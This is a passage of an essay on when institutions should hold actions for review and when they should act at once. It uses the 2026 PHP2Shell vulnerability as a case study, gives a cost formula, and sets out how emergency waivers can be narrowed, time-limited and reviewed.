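PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found bugs in it that seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. Details leaked on 20 October, before a fix was ready (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*).

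Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update immediately and to consider going offline if they couldn't, according to Heaton's *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (2026). Scores of sites closed or restricted their services, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed Wikipedia first among them. Japanese banks also went offline. The fix came out on 21 October at 14:00 UTC, according to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026), so the closures had a clear end point and a well-organised site could reopen soon afterwards.

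Nobody has published a total cost, and the benefit is even harder to measure. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Deniz notes that a researcher broke into an unpatched test server in about 19 hours. The lack of known break-ins could mean that closing and patching worked, or that few attackers were skilled enough. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. Site owners had to make their decisions before anyone knew the answer. Closing an encyclopedia for a few hours to avoid a break-in seems reasonable, but the choice is harder for a bank whose customers cannot pay their bills while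 it is closed.

One decision in the same emergency should not have waited. Heaton told businesses to install the fix that day instead of at their next scheduled maintenance. A company that normally tests updates for a week had good reason to shorten the testing, because a bad update might break its website for an afternoon, while an intruder could steal its customers' data.

### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

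The hardest objection to deferral is that people can die while a proposal waits, and that a rival may not wait at all. Both are true, so an institution needs a way to decide which actions to hold. Holding a proposal for review is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *d* is the detection rate of the review it would eventually get, *E* is the harm if a wrong proposal goes through, and *D* is the harm of delaying a sound one. The left side is the harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes.

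In the ten-reviewer example, 2.9% of proposals are wrong and a full review catches 80% of those, so waiting is worthwhile if an error does more than 42 times as much harm as a delay. That threshold falls to five times for the high-risk proposals, 20% of which are wrong, and rises to 124 times for the low-risk ones.

| Proposal | Harm if a sound one waits | Harm if a wrong one goes ahead | Better choice |
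|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance to a suspected heart attack | The patient may die within minutes | A wasted trip | Go ahead |
| Disconnect a computer that seems infected | The intrusion may spread | One employee can't work for an hour | Go ahead and review afterwards |
| Stop a family's benefits on suspicion of fraud | A few more wrongful payments | The family has no income | Wait |
| Bomb a building listed in a ten-year-old record | The target will probably be there tomorrow | Many civilians may die | Wait |
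| Fire on an aircraft that may be attacking | The ship's crew may die | Everyone on board may die | Depends on *p* |

A crisis can change these answers. If the ambulance is the last one free, another patient may die because of a wasted trip. The final row resembles the choice the crew of the USS *Vincennes* faced in 1988. Both mistakes in that row can kill many people, so any seconds available are best used to identify the aircraft.

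If the reviewer cannot see the information that would reveal the error, *d* is close to zero, and holding the proposal adds delay without preventing harm. The formula's other inputs are guesses, and the people who want an action approved tend to supply the figure for *D*. An institution should settle rough values for each type of action in calm periods, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

A rival's speed matters only if acting sooner would stop the rival. Ship defences have seconds to stop an incoming missile, but a factory that has stood in place for years does not become an urgent target just because the enemy is moving fast elsewhere. It may also be possible to block the rival without approving anything risky. Heaton reported that Amazon found an attempt on 17 October to exploit the PHP flaws, four days before the official announcement. The attackers were already acting, but site owners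 could shut them out by closing their sites.

When decisions cannot wait, people can do the reviewing beforehand by agreeing which actions a system may take alone, where, for how long and how many times. They should favour actions that someone can reverse. The system then acts without a human in the loop, and the institution should say so openly. Requiring someone to sign off within three seconds would put a name in the log without giving that person time to review the decision.

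### Who may lift the rule

No list made in advance will cover every emergency, so someone must be able to lift a deferral rule. But that person may also be under pressure to produce results. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly had warnings and the authority to wait, but bypassed the warnings. The power to lift the rule should therefore belong to someone who answers for the errors and isn't judged by the number of approvals. If one person is too easy to pressure, the institution can require two people from different departments to agree.

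A waiver should also be narrow. NATS exempted particular flights after its staff had confirmed that each was safe. California's leaders, by contrast, suspended entire checks on unemployment claims in 2020 and left a large backlog of postponed work. Laws often define emergency exceptions by broad purposes such as public security, so it is more important that the institution itself name the exact actions a waiver covers.

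A waiver that is meant to end when the crisis is over can become permanent, since someone can always argue that the crisis isn't over. The waiver should lapse after a few hours unless a different person renews it, and it should cover a limited number of actions. Naito similarly suggests tying hardship waivers in Flow-by-Flow to a verified person and limiting them in each period, so that nobody could use them to clear submissions in bulk. Besanson wants every threshold and response in a system's rules to have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes. If a waiver counts as a change to those rules, anyone can see who made it and how long it has lasted.

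Actions taken under the waiver still need review. If the institution with ten reviewers lifted its rule for two hours and let through the 300 excess proposals an hour, 600 would go ahead unreviewed, and about 17 of them would be wrong. Reviewing all 600 afterwards would take 20 hours of the team's spare capacity. The team could start with a random sample, and the institution could refuse to renew the waiver until someone had reviewed that sample.

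A waiver that expires automatically could lapse at three in the morning while people still depend on it. The first renewal should therefore be quick, perhaps a call to one senior person on duty, and each later one should be harder to get. After three days, say, the institution could treat another renewal as a permanent policy change that needs the same approval as any other.
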